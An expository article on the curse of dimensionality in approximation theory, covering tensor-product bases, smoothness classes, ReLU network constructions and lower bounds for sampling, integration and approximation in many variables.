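# The Curse of Dimensionality in Tensor-Product Approximation and How Compositional Structure Lets Neural Networks Avoid It

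## What does it mean to approximate a function, and how is the cost counted?

Approximation theory studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones. A function here is a rule that takes d numbers and returns one number. For example, a weather model might take the temperature, pressure and humidity at a location (d = 3) and return tomorrow's rainfall, and an image classifier might take a million pixel values and return the probability that the picture contains a dog. A computer can't store the output for every possible input, because there are infinitely many. It can store a finite list of numbers and a fixed recipe that turns the list and an input into an output. The theory is about how long the list must be for these outputs to be close to the function's true values.

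The target function f is unknown but belongs to a known class, so an approximation method must be able to come within a chosen error ε of every function in that class. The aim is to find the smallest number N of adjustable parameters that makes this possible. N is usually modest for one or two variables but can be enormous for many. A standard method multiplies one-variable functions together. With q such functions for each of d variables, it has q^d products to weight, which is the simplest form of the "curse of dimensionality". Neural networks with several layers can avoid the curse when the target is composed of functions that each take only a few inputs.

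### Error, class and worst case

Every input variable runs from 0 to 1. The maximum norm of a function f, written ‖f‖, is the largest absolute value f takes on its domain. The error of using g in place of f is then ‖f − g‖, the widest vertical gap between the two graphs. For example, if f(x) = x² and g(x) = x, the gap is x − x², which is widest at x = 1/2, so the error is 1/4. One narrow spike in the gap can make this error large even if g fits f closely everywhere else. Statisticians more often use the mean squared error, which averages the squared gap over all inputs, so a narrow spike has little effect on it.

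Any single known function f can be represented exactly with one parameter, by taking f itself as the only building block and multiplying it by 1. The number of parameters is therefore informative only when the method must be fixed before f is known. For this reason, DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in their long survey *Neural Network Approximation*, judge a method on a whole class of functions. For each f in the class, we find the smallest error that the method can reach with N parameters, and the worst-case error is the largest of these over the class. This measure is pessimistic. An average would also make sense, as DeVore and colleagues point out, if we had a probability distribution over the target functions, but we rarely do.

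The most important classes here are smoothness classes. A function f of one variable is Lipschitz with constant 1 if |f(x) − f(y)| is never more than |x − y|. Its graph can have corners, as |x − 1/2| does, but is never steeper than 45 degrees. If f must also have a second derivative between −1 and 1, its slope can change only gradually, so its graph has no corners. In general, the smoothness class of order m contains all functions of d variables whose partial derivatives up to order m are bounded by a fixed constant. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026), like many papers, instead requires the derivatives of order m − 1 to be Lipschitz, so the class of order 1 consists of Lipschitz functions. This admits functions whose derivatives of order m − 1 have corners, but changes little else.

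### One variable, with hat functions

A basis expansion is a weighted sum of simple functions from a fixed set, called a basis, and its parameters are the weights. One example is the basis of hat functions, defined on q evenly spaced grid points from 0 to 1, a distance h = 1/(q − 1) apart. The hat at a given grid point has height 1 there, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring points, and stays at 0 beyond them. If each hat is weighted by the value of f at its grid point, the sum g equals f at every grid point and is a straight line between neighbouring points.

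How far off can it be? Pick an x between two neighbouring grid points a and a + h, and write x = a + th with t between 0 and 1. Only two hats are nonzero there, with heights 1 − t and t, so

g(x) = (1 − t) f(a) + t f(a + h).

If f is Lipschitz, f(a) differs from f(x) by at most th, and f(a + h) differs from f(x) by at most (1 − t)h. The weighted average of the two values therefore differs from f(x) by at most (1 − t)·th + t·(1 − t)h = 2t(1 − t)h, which is largest midway between the grid points, where it equals h/2. A zigzag function that is zero at every grid point and rises to h/2 midway between them is Lipschitz and attains this bound, because its interpolant is zero everywhere.

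If f has a second derivative of size at most 1, the bound improves to h²/8. Near x, f differs from its tangent line at x by at most half the squared distance from x. Joining the dots reproduces a straight line exactly, so only these differences contribute to the error, which is at most (1 − t)(th)²/2 + t((1 − t)h)²/2 = t(1 − t)h²/2 ≤ h²/8.

So the error falls like 1/q for Lipschitz functions and like 1/q² for twice differentiable ones. The number of hats that these bounds require looks like this:

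| Allowed error ε | Hats for a Lipschitz function | Hats for a function with second derivative at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 501 | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 5,001 | 37 |

Reducing ε by a factor of 100 requires about 100 times as many hats in the Lipschitz column and roughly 10 times as many in the other, since N grows like ε^(−1/m), with m = 1 in the first case and m = 2 in the second. Additional smoothness does not improve the rate for hats. The function x²/2 has derivatives of every order, yet its interpolation error is exactly h²/8, and no other choice of weights improves on the 1/q² rate. Getting a faster rate from a third or fourth derivative requires curved pieces instead of straight ones.

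### Networks: weighted sums and one bend

A neural network is built from neurons. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

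A shallow network has one layer of neurons between input and output, a "hidden" layer, and its output is a weighted sum of their results plus a constant. A deep network has several hidden layers, and the neurons of each layer take as inputs the results of the layer before. Depth is the number of hidden layers, and width is the number of neurons in each. With d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of width W, DeVore and colleagues count

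(d + 1)W + W(W + 1)(L − 1) + (W + 1)

parameters when every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. For ten inputs and width 20 that makes 241 parameters with one hidden layer and 1,081 with three.

A hat function can be written as a sum of ReLUs. On the interval from 0 to 1, the hat with its peak at 1/2 equals 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), where the first term has slope 2 and the second changes the total slope to −2 after the midpoint. The whole interpolant g is also a shallow ReLU network. It is the sum of the constant f(0), one neuron that sets the slope on the first interval, and one neuron at each interior grid point, weighted by the change of slope there. *Deep neural network approximation theory for high-dimensional functions* (2021) gives the weights in full. With q grid points, this takes q − 1 neurons. Each neuron also has an inner weight and a bias, so the network has 3q −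 2 parameters, while the hat expansion has q. The extra parameters let the network move its bends to where f curves most. They do not improve the rate for the worst Lipschitz function, because no placement of the bends can follow a zigzag with far more teeth than the network has bends.

Depth lets a network feed one function into another, which a weighted sum of hats cannot do. If H is the hat above, then H(H(x)) has two teeth instead of one and takes two hidden layers of two neurons each. Every further layer of two neurons doubles the number of teeth. However deep a ReLU network is, its output still consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so it can only approximate even the simple product x₁x₂.

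With enough neurons, neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved results of this kind in 1989. This property, called universality, explains very little of neural networks' success, although popular accounts often cite it as the reason. DeVore and colleagues observe that polynomials and the other standard families used in numerical analysis are universal too. Nagler adds that the 1989 theorems leave open how large the network, measured by N, must be for a given accuracy.

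### Where the phrase comes from

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, coined "dynamic programming" as a name for the theory of multi-stage decision processes, in which someone makes a series of choices that each change the state of a system. An inventory manager deciding every month how much to order is one example. Bellman's method computes, stage by stage, a function that assigns to each state the best result still achievable from there. The computer has to store that function before it can go on to the next stage, which becomes difficult as the number of variables grows. In the university course notes *The Curse of Dimensionality*, Ellis (2024) quotes the end of Bellman's complaint about this: "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'." Ellis cites it from the preface of a 1956 technical report. Bellman's book *Dynamic Programming*,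 the usual reference for the phrase, followed in 1957.

A table with 100 values for each of d variables has 100^d entries. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) noted in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* that three variables, which need a million entries, were already too many for the fast memory of the day. They proposed storing the weights of a polynomial expansion instead, using extra computing time to save memory "which does not exist". For five variables and polynomials of degree up to 10, they counted 3,003 weights against ten billion table entries. Whether degree 10 is accurate enough depends on the function, and their only numerical test had a single variable, where the two methods agreed to within 0.014 at the seven points they printed.

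Bellman's remark concerned one way of storing a function. Numerical analysts now tend to use the phrase more strictly, as in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Curse of dimension*, where a problem suffers from the curse if the cost of even the best possible algorithm grows exponentially with d. Showing this requires a proof that covers all algorithms. The encyclopedia lists function approximation among such problems but not convex optimization, so a large number of variables does not by itself make a problem intractable.

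### Three costs under one name

"Cost" can mean at least three quantities, and much confusion about neural networks comes from conflating them. The first is the number of parameters needed to represent a function f to within ε when f is fully known. The second is the number n of examples (input-output pairs) needed to learn f when it is unknown. The third is the computation needed to find good parameter values. Petersen and Zech divide the theory of deep learning along the same lines, into approximation, statistical learning and optimization.

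Even for a function of one variable, the number of examples needed can be far larger than the number of parameters. If someone supplies exact values of f at the grid points, q examples determine q hats, so the two numbers are equal. Real measurements contain noise, and averaging it down to a level ε takes about 1/ε² readings in each stretch of the interval where the approximation has a weight to set. A Lipschitz function needs about 1/ε such stretches, so the total is roughly 1/ε³ examples. For ε = 0.01 that is a million examples, while about 50 hats suffice to represent the function. Nagler proves that ReLU networks of suitable size, fitted to n noisy examples, reach an expected mean squared error of order n^(−2m/(2m + d)), and a lower bound that Charles Stone published in 1982 shows that no method can achieve a better rate. If ε now stands for the root of the mean squared error, this rate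 requires on the order of ε^(−(2 + d/m)) examples, which agrees with the rough count of 1/ε³ when d = m = 1. The number of variables enters the exponent through d/m, and noise adds the 2.

Training can take a very long time even with unlimited parameters and examples. Na and Yang (2025), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, studied shallow networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training in which the parameters change continuously in the direction that reduces the error fastest. They proved that for every m below d/2 there is a target function of d variables, with m continuous derivatives, for which bringing half the mean squared error below a level δ takes time of at least order δ^(−(d − 2m)/(4m)). For m = 2 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is about 30 units of time with ten variables and 10^24 with a hundred. The bound holds for any number of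 neurons and examples. It applies only to shallow networks and describes the worst target in the class, so a network may learn a particular smooth function much faster.

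## Why does a tensor-product basis need exponentially many terms?

A weighted sum of q hat functions, one per grid point, can approximate a function of one variable. The usual way to extend this to several variables is to multiply together one hat function per variable, in every possible combination. These products form a tensor-product basis. With ten hat functions per variable, the basis has 100 members for two variables and 100 million for eight.

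### Two variables: a grid of bumps

Call the one-variable functions b₁, …, b_q. If x₂ has a fixed value, f depends on x₁ alone, and the hats approximate it by a₁b₁(x₁) + … + a_q b_q(x₁). The weights change with the value of x₂, so each weight is itself a function of one variable, a_i(x₂). Hats can approximate each of these functions too, using q weights apiece. Substituting these expansions gives

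g(x₁, x₂) = Σ c(i, j) b_i(x₁) b_j(x₂), with i and j each running from 1 to q.

Each of the q functions a_i has q weights, so there are q² weights in all. The textbook chapter *Tensor Product Spline Surfaces* builds its surfaces this way.

Each product is a bump over the unit square. For q = 3 the hats peak at 0, 1/2 and 1, so the nine products peak at the nine points of a 3 × 3 grid. The middle bump has height 1 at the centre of the square and falls to 0 at the edges. It is shaped like a pyramid with sagging corners, with height 1/2 halfway from the centre to the middle of a side but only 1/4 halfway to a corner. At each grid point one bump equals 1 and the others equal 0, so g matches f there if c(i, j) is the value of f at that point. Elsewhere at most four bumps overlap, and g is a weighted average of the four surrounding values of f.

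A sum of the form u(x₁) + v(x₂) would take only 2q weights, but in such a sum the effect of changing x₁ can't depend on x₂. Its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore add up to the same total as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). For x₁x₂, these totals are 1 and 0, so every such sum differs from x₁x₂ by at least 1/4 at one or more of these four points. The grid of bumps reproduces x₁x₂ exactly.

### Any number of variables

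A third variable turns each of the q² weights into a function of x₃, which needs q weights of its own, so the total becomes q³. Every further variable multiplies the total by q again. For d variables,

g(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ c(i, j, …, r) b_i(x₁) b_j(x₂) ⋯ b_r(x_d),

with d indices that each run from 1 to q, and one free weight for each of the q^d combinations. *A Physics-Informed B-Spline Framework for Continuous Approximation of Flow Data* (2026) has the same formula with a different number of functions for each variable, in which case the number of weights is the product of those numbers.

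The argument works for any one-variable basis of q functions. Polynomials of degree at most p have the basis 1, x, …, x^p, so q = p + 1, and the products are monomials such as x₁³x₂. B-splines are bumps made of polynomial pieces, and the hats are B-splines of degree 1. Cutting the interval into s equal parts gives q = s + p B-splines of degree p. Fourier modes are the constant 1 and the waves cos(2πjx) and sin(2πjx) for j = 1, …, K, so q = 2K + 1. Polynomials of degree at most 4, cubic B-splines on two subintervals and Fourier modes up to frequency 2 all have q = 5, so each basis gives 5^8 = 390,625 products in eight variables.

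### No product is redundant

Every product in the list is needed if the one-variable functions are linearly independent, meaning that no b_i is a weighted sum of the rest, because then no product is a weighted sum of the others. For two variables, suppose that Σ c(i, j) b_i(x₁) b_j(x₂) is zero everywhere. For a fixed x₂, this is a weighted sum of b₁(x₁), …, b_q(x₁), in which b_i(x₁) has the weight Σ_j c(i, j) b_j(x₂). Since the b_i are independent, each weight must be zero. That holds for every x₂, so by independence again every c(i, j) is zero. Repeating the step for each further variable proves the claim for any d.

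Every function in the span of the products therefore has exactly one set of q^d weights, and for almost all of these functions every weight is nonzero. Setting a particular weight to zero imposes one linear equation on the q^d weights, and the solutions form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. If the weights were drawn at random from a normal distribution, they would all be nonzero with probability one.

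Dropping terms with small weights might do little harm, but we can't tell which weights are small without knowing f. If the basis leaves out one bump and f happens to be that bump, all the remaining bumps are zero at its peak, where f equals 1. The error is then at least 1, no better than approximating f by zero. Sparse grids leave out most products of a multi-scale version of the hats, but their accuracy depends on bounds on derivatives taken in all variables at once.

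Some functions have q^d nonzero weights in a tensor-product basis but can be described with far fewer numbers. In *An Introduction to Function Approximation for Machine Learning*, Tresp (2024) gives the example of a single product f₁(x₁)f₂(x₂)⋯f_d(x_d). Each factor has q weights, so d·q numbers determine the whole function. With q = 10 and d = 20, 200 numbers determine all 10^20 weights. The tensor-product basis still uses 10^20 weights because it assigns a separate free weight to every combination of one-dimensional basis functions.

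### The count against the memory that exists

A computer normally stores a weight in 8 bytes. For q = 10 the basis then takes up the following space:

| Variables d | Products 10^d | Memory | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 bytes | A line of text |
| 2 | 100 | 800 bytes | Half a page of text |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 800 megabytes | Fits on a phone |
| 20 | 10^20 | 800 exabytes | Most of the data center storage in the world in 2024 |
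| 784 | 10^784 | 8 × 10^784 bytes | The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms |

El Capitan, the world's second-fastest supercomputer in November 2026 according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), has 5.4 petabytes of main memory (Tom's Hardware, *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer with 1.7 exaflops*). That is enough to store the weights for 14 variables but not for 15. For 20 variables, the weights would take up about 800 exabytes, the memory of about 150,000 such machines. *Forecast Analysis* (Kim, Unsworth and colleagues, 2024) puts the capacity of all data centers at just over 1,000 exabytes in 2024. One more variable raises the requirement to 8,000 exabytes, slightly more than the 7,900 exabytes of storage installed worldwide in 2021, according to IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere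 by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026*.

The last row corresponds to a 28 × 28 pixel image, about the size of a small icon. Even a coarser basis with only two functions per pixel, a constant and a straight line, has 2^784 products, or about 10^236.

Practical work runs into this limit at around ten variables. *Tensor-based multivariate function approximation* (Poussot-Vassal, Gosea and colleagues, 2025) compares approximation methods on 50 test functions, storing each function's values on a full grid. The grids take 7.63 megabytes for six variables, 76.3 for seven and 763 for eight, which matches ten points per axis. The grid for ten variables takes only 461 megabytes, which matches six points per axis. Ten points per axis would have taken about 80 gigabytes.

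### Coordinatewise degree and total degree

"Degree at most p" can refer to a polynomial's coordinatewise degree or its total degree, and the number of terms differs enormously between the two. The coordinatewise degree of a monomial is the highest power of any single variable, and the total degree is the sum of the powers, so x₁⁴x₂⁴ has coordinatewise degree 4 and total degree 8. The tensor-product basis contains all (p + 1)^d monomials in d variables of coordinatewise degree at most p.

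Each monomial of total degree at most p in d variables corresponds to a way of distributing p identical tokens among the d variables and one spare box for unused tokens. If the tokens are in a row, d dividers separate the d + 1 groups, so a monomial is a choice of which p of the d + p positions hold tokens. There are therefore C(d + p, p) = (d + p)!/(d! p!) monomials. For eight variables and p = 4, this gives C(12, 4) = 495, while the tensor-product basis has 5^8 = 390,625 products. Bellman and Dreyfus counted C(15, 10) = 3,003 weights for five variables and degree 10, where the tensor-product basis would have needed 11^5 = 161,051.

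For fixed p, the number of monomials of total degree at most p, C(d + p, p), grows only like a power of d. At p = 4 it is roughly d⁴/24 for large d, or about 16 billion monomials for the 784-pixel image. A single large server can store that many weights, but keeping the number of terms manageable at a fixed degree does not necessarily lift the curse.

However, the two bases aren't equally accurate at the same p. Trefethen (2016), in *Multivariate polynomial approximation in the hypercube*, considered analytic functions, which equal their own power series near every point, and assumed that they are about equally complicated in all directions. The error is then at most of order ρ^(−p) for coordinatewise degree p and ρ^(−p/√d) for total degree p, where ρ > 1 depends on the function. By these rates, the total degree has to be √d times as high to reach the same accuracy. For eight variables, matching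 coordinatewise degree 4 takes total degree 12, which requires 125,970 monomials instead of 495. That is still about a third of the 390,625 in the tensor-product basis, but the saving is far smaller than at equal p. Trefethen's rates are upper bounds, though the paper's numerical experiments with two variables agree with them.

A smaller error also requires a higher p, whichever degree one uses. For eight variables the counts rise as follows:

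| Degree p | Coordinatewise degree at most p | Total degree at most p |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 390,625 | 495 |
| 8 | 43,046,721 | 12,870 |
| 16 | 6,975,757,441 | 735,471 |
| 32 | about 1.4 × 10^12 | 76,904,685 |

When p is much larger than d, the total-degree count is close to p^d/d!, so doubling p multiplies it by nearly 2^d, as it does for the tensor-product basis. *Bernstein-Walsh theory associated to convex bodies and applications to multivariate approximation theory* (2017) shows that, for a family of definitions of degree, the number of terms grows like a constant times p^d, and only the constant depends on the definition.

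Could p stay fixed while d grows, if a moderate error is good enough? For a smoothness class it can't. Consider

f(x₁, …, x_d) = (2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1)⋯(2x_d − 1),

which equals 1 or −1 at every corner of the unit cube. Let g be any polynomial of total degree below d. Each monomial in g lacks at least one variable. Pair up the corners that differ only in that variable: the monomial has the same value at both corners of a pair, while f has opposite signs there. The products of f with the monomial therefore cancel when added over all corners, and so do the products of f with g. The average of f·(f − g) over the corners is then the average of f², which is 1, so |f − g| must be at least 1 at some corner. The zero function does as well as any polynomial of total degree below d.

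The partial derivatives of f of order up to m never exceed 2^m in size, however large d is. Dividing f by 2^m puts it in the class whose derivatives are at most 1, and its error is then 2^(−m). For any allowed error below that, the total degree must be at least d, and the basis must contain at least C(2d, d) monomials, which is at least 2^d. For d = 20 this is about 138 billion, and for d = 784 about 10^470.

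### Why practitioners use tensor products all the same

*Sparse-grids-like surrogate models enhanced with gradient information* (2026) recommends tensor products for their simplicity, but calls them practical only for a very small number of variables. Many applications have few variables. A curved surface in a design program has two, and a flow of air or water has at most four (three for space and one for time). *A Physics-Informed B-Spline Framework* fits tensor-product B-splines to flow data. The derivative of a product of one-variable functions is also a product of one-variable functions, so the method can check the fit against the flow equations without estimating derivatives from the data.

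Tensor products also let a programmer reuse one-variable algorithms. With B-splines of degree 2 or more, several bumps overlap at a grid point, so finding the weights from grid values of f means solving a system of equations. For two variables and q = 100, the full system has 10,000 unknown weights and a matrix with 100 million entries. Instead, one can fit a curve in x₁ at each of the 100 grid values of x₂, then interpolate the weights of those curves in the x₂ direction. Both steps are one-variable problems.

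Pereyra and Scherer (1973), in *Efficient computer manipulation of tensor products with applications to multidimensional approximation*, showed that solving for the weights in d variables takes d·q² stored matrix entries instead of q^(2d). De Boor, in *Efficient Computer Manipulation of Tensor Products*, then reduced the calculation to one call of a one-variable routine per axis, with each call handling many sets of data at once. If solving one set takes about q² operations, the total is about d·q^(d+1). For eight variables and q = 10, that is 8 billion operations, which takes seconds, while general elimination on the full system would take on the order of 10^24. The method still has to compute and store all q^d weights.

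About ε^(−1/m) suitable functions per axis are enough for an error of ε, so the tensor-product basis needs N of order ε^(−d/m). Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Why and When Can Deep* that no reasonable method, including one that uses another basis, can improve on this order if only the smoothness class of f is known.

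## How does smoothness set the number of terms, and can enough smoothness remove the curse?

The order ε^(−d/m) comes from cutting the unit cube into cells and approximating f separately in each one. The smoother f is, the larger the cells can be, so the method needs fewer of them. This can greatly reduce the number of terms, but the number still grows exponentially with d, and for some classes of functions it does so even if f has derivatives of every order.

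### Counting cells

The unit cube splits into (1/h)^d cells of side h. In each cell, we approximate f by its Taylor polynomial at the centre, which is the polynomial of total degree at most m − 1 that matches f and its partial derivatives up to order m − 1 at that point. For one variable and m = 2, this is the tangent line at the midpoint of the interval, and the error is at most h²/8, as it was for hat functions.

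For d variables, Taylor's theorem gives an error of at most (dh/2)^m/m! if no partial derivative of order m exceeds 1 in size. With d and m fixed, this bound is a constant times h^m. If we set the constant to 1, the bound equals ε when h = ε^(1/m), which gives h^(−d) = ε^(−d/m) cells. The polynomial in each cell has C(d + m − 1, m − 1) coefficients, a number that doesn't depend on ε, so N is of order ε^(−d/m).

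A tensor-product basis can match this accuracy with a number of terms of the same order. For each variable, the basis uses the powers 1, x, …, x^(m−1) on each of the 1/h intervals, which gives q = m/h functions. On each cell, the products of these functions include every monomial in the Taylor polynomial, so the best weighted sum of the products is at least as accurate as the piecewise Taylor approximation. There are (m/h)^d products, which is again of order ε^(−d/m).

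For ε = 0.01 and m = 2, h = 0.1 and there are 10^d cells, which is a thousand for three variables, ten billion for ten and 10^20 for twenty. These counts are too low because they set the constant in the error bound to 1. The full bound for m = 2 is d²h²/8, so for ten variables h can be at most 0.028. That takes 36 cells per axis, or about 3.7 × 10^15 cells, each with 11 coefficients.

The construction uses the derivatives of f at the centres of the cells, which are unavailable to a user who can only evaluate f. Krieg (2018), in *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions*, adds a small cloud of sample points around each point of a regular grid and approximates the derivatives by differences between neighbouring values. Each cloud has at most (d + 1)^(m−1) points, regardless of ε.

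### When m grows with d

The exponent d/m is called the effective dimension. For ε = 0.01, and with constants set to 1, ε^(−d/m) takes these values:

| Variables d | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^20 | 10^10 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 10^20 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10^200 | 10^100 | 10^20 | 10^10 |

The exponent for 20 variables with m = 20 is the same as for one variable with m = 1. To keep the exponent at 2 or below as d increases, m must be at least d/2, so smoothness has to grow with dimension. This is a strong condition, because a function of 20 variables has about 138 billion partial derivatives of order up to 20, and the class of order 20 requires the same bound on all of them.

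Requiring derivatives to be bounded by 1 is much more restrictive at high orders. For example, sin(2πx₁) completes one oscillation across the cube, and its 20th derivative reaches (2π)^20, or about 10^16. The class of order 20 therefore contains this wave only if its amplitude is at most about 10^(−16), while the class of order 2 allows an amplitude of about 0.025.

Sobolev spaces measure derivatives by their mean square rather than their maximum. In these spaces, the value of a function at a point is well defined only if m exceeds d/2 (*A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules*, 2026). With fewer derivatives, functions can have infinitely high spikes.

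Even when m grows in proportion to d, the saving is smaller than the table suggests, because the table doesn't count the coefficients in each cell. For d = m = 20, the polynomial in a single cell has C(39, 19) coefficients, or about 69 billion. The exponent d/m describes how fast N grows as ε shrinks with d and m fixed, whereas the curse of dimensionality concerns growth in d with ε fixed. The exponent alone therefore can't show whether smoothness removes the curse.

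### Why no choice of sample points helps for Lipschitz functions

For Lipschitz functions, no method can manage with far fewer sample points than a grid, however it places them, and the proof takes only a few lines. The class contains all functions f for which |f(x) − f(y)| never exceeds the distance between x and y, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, prove the lower bound for an easier task, estimating the average of f over the cube, which equals its integral.

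Suppose a method estimates the integral of f from its values at n points, and may use earlier values to choose later points. On the zero function, it picks some set of n points. Let F(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of these points. F, called a fooling function, and −F both belong to the class and are zero at all n points. The method therefore picks the same points and gives the same answer for both. If the integral of F is I, the integral of −F is −I, so the answer is wrong by at least I for one of the two.

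It remains to show that I is large. Centre a cube of side a on each sample point, with a chosen so that n·a^d = 1/2. Together these cubes cover at most half of the unit cube. Everywhere else F is at least a/2, so I is at least a/4. Since a = (1/(2n))^(1/d), which is at least half of n^(−1/d), the error is at least n^(−1/d)/8. An error of ε therefore requires

n ≥ (1/(8ε))^d.

For d = 20 and ε = 0.0125, that is 10^20 samples.

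Any approximation that is within ε of f everywhere also gives the integral to within ε, so approximating f takes at least as many samples as integrating it. The same function F gives a sharper bound for the maximum error. If n cubes of side a, centred at the samples, have a total volume below 1, some point lies outside all of them, and F is at least a/2 there. Letting a approach n^(−1/d) shows that the maximum error is at least n^(−1/d)/2. An error of ε therefore requires at least (1/(2ε))^d samples, or 40^20 ≈ 10^32 in the example. A grid achieves this bound if we divide the unit cube into 40^20 equal cells and use the value of f at each cell's centre throughout the cell.

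Computing the integral takes almost as many samples. *Optimal Quadrature and the Curse of Dimensionality for a Veronese Class* (Novak and Sengelen Sevim, 2026) gives the smallest possible worst-case error with q^d samples as d/(d + 1) times 1/(2q), a result that goes back to a 1979 paper by Sukharev. In 20 dimensions, nearly all of a cell's volume lies close to its boundary, so the average distance to the centre is 20/21 of the largest distance. An error of 0.0125 takes more than 38^20 samples, about 4 × 10^31.

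These bounds count samples. Lower bounds on the number of parameters in a network need a different kind of proof.

### What more derivatives buy

The Soviet mathematician Nikolai Bakhvalov proved in 1959 that integrating functions with m bounded derivatives takes on the order of ε^(−d/m) function values, for fixed d and m. How the constants depended on d remained unclear for more than fifty years. The known lower bound contained a factor that was exponentially small in d, and the upper bound one that was exponentially large. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2016), in *Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces*, closed most of this gap. If all partial derivatives up to order m are at most 1 in size, the number of function values lies between

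(c·d/ε)^(d/m) and (C·d/ε)^(d/m)

for every d and every ε below 1/2, where c and C depend only on m.

A product rule attains the upper bound. It is built from a one-variable rule, such as Gaussian quadrature, that estimates an integral as a weighted average of q values, with positive weights that add up to 1 and an error of at most a constant times q^(−m). Applying this rule along every axis takes q^d points. If we replace the d integrals by the rule one axis at a time, each replacement adds at most the one-variable error, because averaging over the other axes can't magnify it. The total error is at most d times the one-variable error, so q of order (d/ε)^(1/m) is enough. Novak (2023), in *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration*, remarks that product rules are almost optimal for these classes, although people often call them bad in high dimensions.

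The lower bound again uses a fooling function, but the distance function F has creases, so it doesn't belong to the class when m is 2 or more. Hinrichs and colleagues start with a function that is zero near every sample point, rises to 1 a short distance away and stays there. They then replace its value at each point with its average over a small neighbourhood, and repeat this m times in total. Each round makes the function one derivative smoother. The result is still zero at the sample points and 1 over most of the cube, and dividing it by its largest derivative puts it in the class.

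Bounds that match except for the constants c and C can still be very far apart, because c and C are raised to the power d/m. For m = 2 and ε = 0.01, an explicit lower bound that Novak gives is about 19,000 function values for 20 variables and 3 × 10^61 for 100. The explicit upper bound of Hinrichs and colleagues is 15^20 ≈ 3 × 10^23 for 20 variables and 33^100 ≈ 10^152 for 100. For 100 variables, even the lower bound is far too many values to compute. For 20 variables, the bounds differ by 19 orders of magnitude, so these formulas don't settle whether a laptop could compute the integral.

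Recovering the whole function takes more samples than integrating it. Krieg shows that for even m, approximation in the maximum norm takes on the order of (√d·ε^(−1/m))^d samples. At a fixed ε this grows like d^(d/2) for every even m, while the number of samples needed for integration grows like d^(d/m). For m = 4 and d = 100, these factors are 10^100 and 10^50. With more derivatives, reducing ε takes fewer additional samples, but the growth with d stays the same, apart from constants that depend on m.

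Integration still suffers from the curse if the smoothness m increases with the dimension d but m ln m grows more slowly than ln d, as Hinrichs and colleagues note. This condition covers only very slow growth in m. In 2016 they described how fast m must increase to break the curse as an open problem.

### Functions with infinitely many derivatives

The extreme case is the class of functions whose partial derivatives of every order are at most 1 in size. This class lies inside the smoothness class of order m for every m, so by the cell count, the error of the best method for fixed d falls faster than any power of 1/n. Even so, Novak and Woźniakowski (2009) proved in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* that approximating these functions in the maximum norm to within any ε below 1 takes at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down.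 A measurement here is any number that depends linearly and continuously on f, such as a function value or an integral.

The product (2x₁ − 1)(2x₂ − 1)⋯(2x_d − 1), which no polynomial of total degree below d approximates well, isn't in this class. Each factor rises from −1 to 1 over an interval of length 1, so its slope is 2, and the product's derivative taken once in each variable is 2^d. Novak and Woźniakowski fix this by combining the variables in pairs. The sum x₁ + x₂ runs from 0 to 2, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 also rises from −1 to 1, but its slope in each variable is only 1.

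Let s = ⌊d/2⌋, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₃ + x₄, and so on up to z_s. Consider all weighted sums of products of different z's. For s = 2, these are the functions a + b·z₁ + c·z₂ + e·z₁z₂. Each z is either in a product or not, so there are 2^s products, each with its own free weight.

No derivative of such a function f can exceed the maximum of |f|. If we fix all the z's except one, f is a straight line in the remaining one, over an interval of length 2. If the line has slope b, its values at the two ends differ by 2|b|, so at least one of them has absolute value |b| or more, and |b| cannot exceed the maximum of |f|. The derivative is also a weighted sum of products of z's, so the same argument bounds every higher derivative. Differentiating with respect to x₁ or x₂ is the same as differentiating with respect to z₁. So f belongs to the class whenever the maximum of |f| is 1.

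Suppose a method takes n < 2^s measurements. Requiring them all to be zero gives n linear equations in 2^s weights, so some nonzero function f satisfies them all. We can scale f so that its largest absolute value is 1. Then f and −f both belong to the class and have the same measurements, so the method returns the same g for both. At a point where |f| = 1, f and −f differ by 2, so g is off by at least 1 for one of them. Returning zero without measuring anything does just as well, because no function in the class exceeds 1 in absolute value.

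The bound is 1,024 measurements for 20 variables, about 10^15 for 100 variables, and about 10^118 for the 784 pixels of a small image. Until a method has taken that many measurements, its worst-case error doesn't fall at all. The fast convergence therefore begins only after a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Novak and Woźniakowski also extend the result to nonlinear measurements of f, as long as they are continuous. If n is below 2^s, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology guarantees that a space with 2^s free weights contains a function f of size 1 such that f and −f have the same n measurements.

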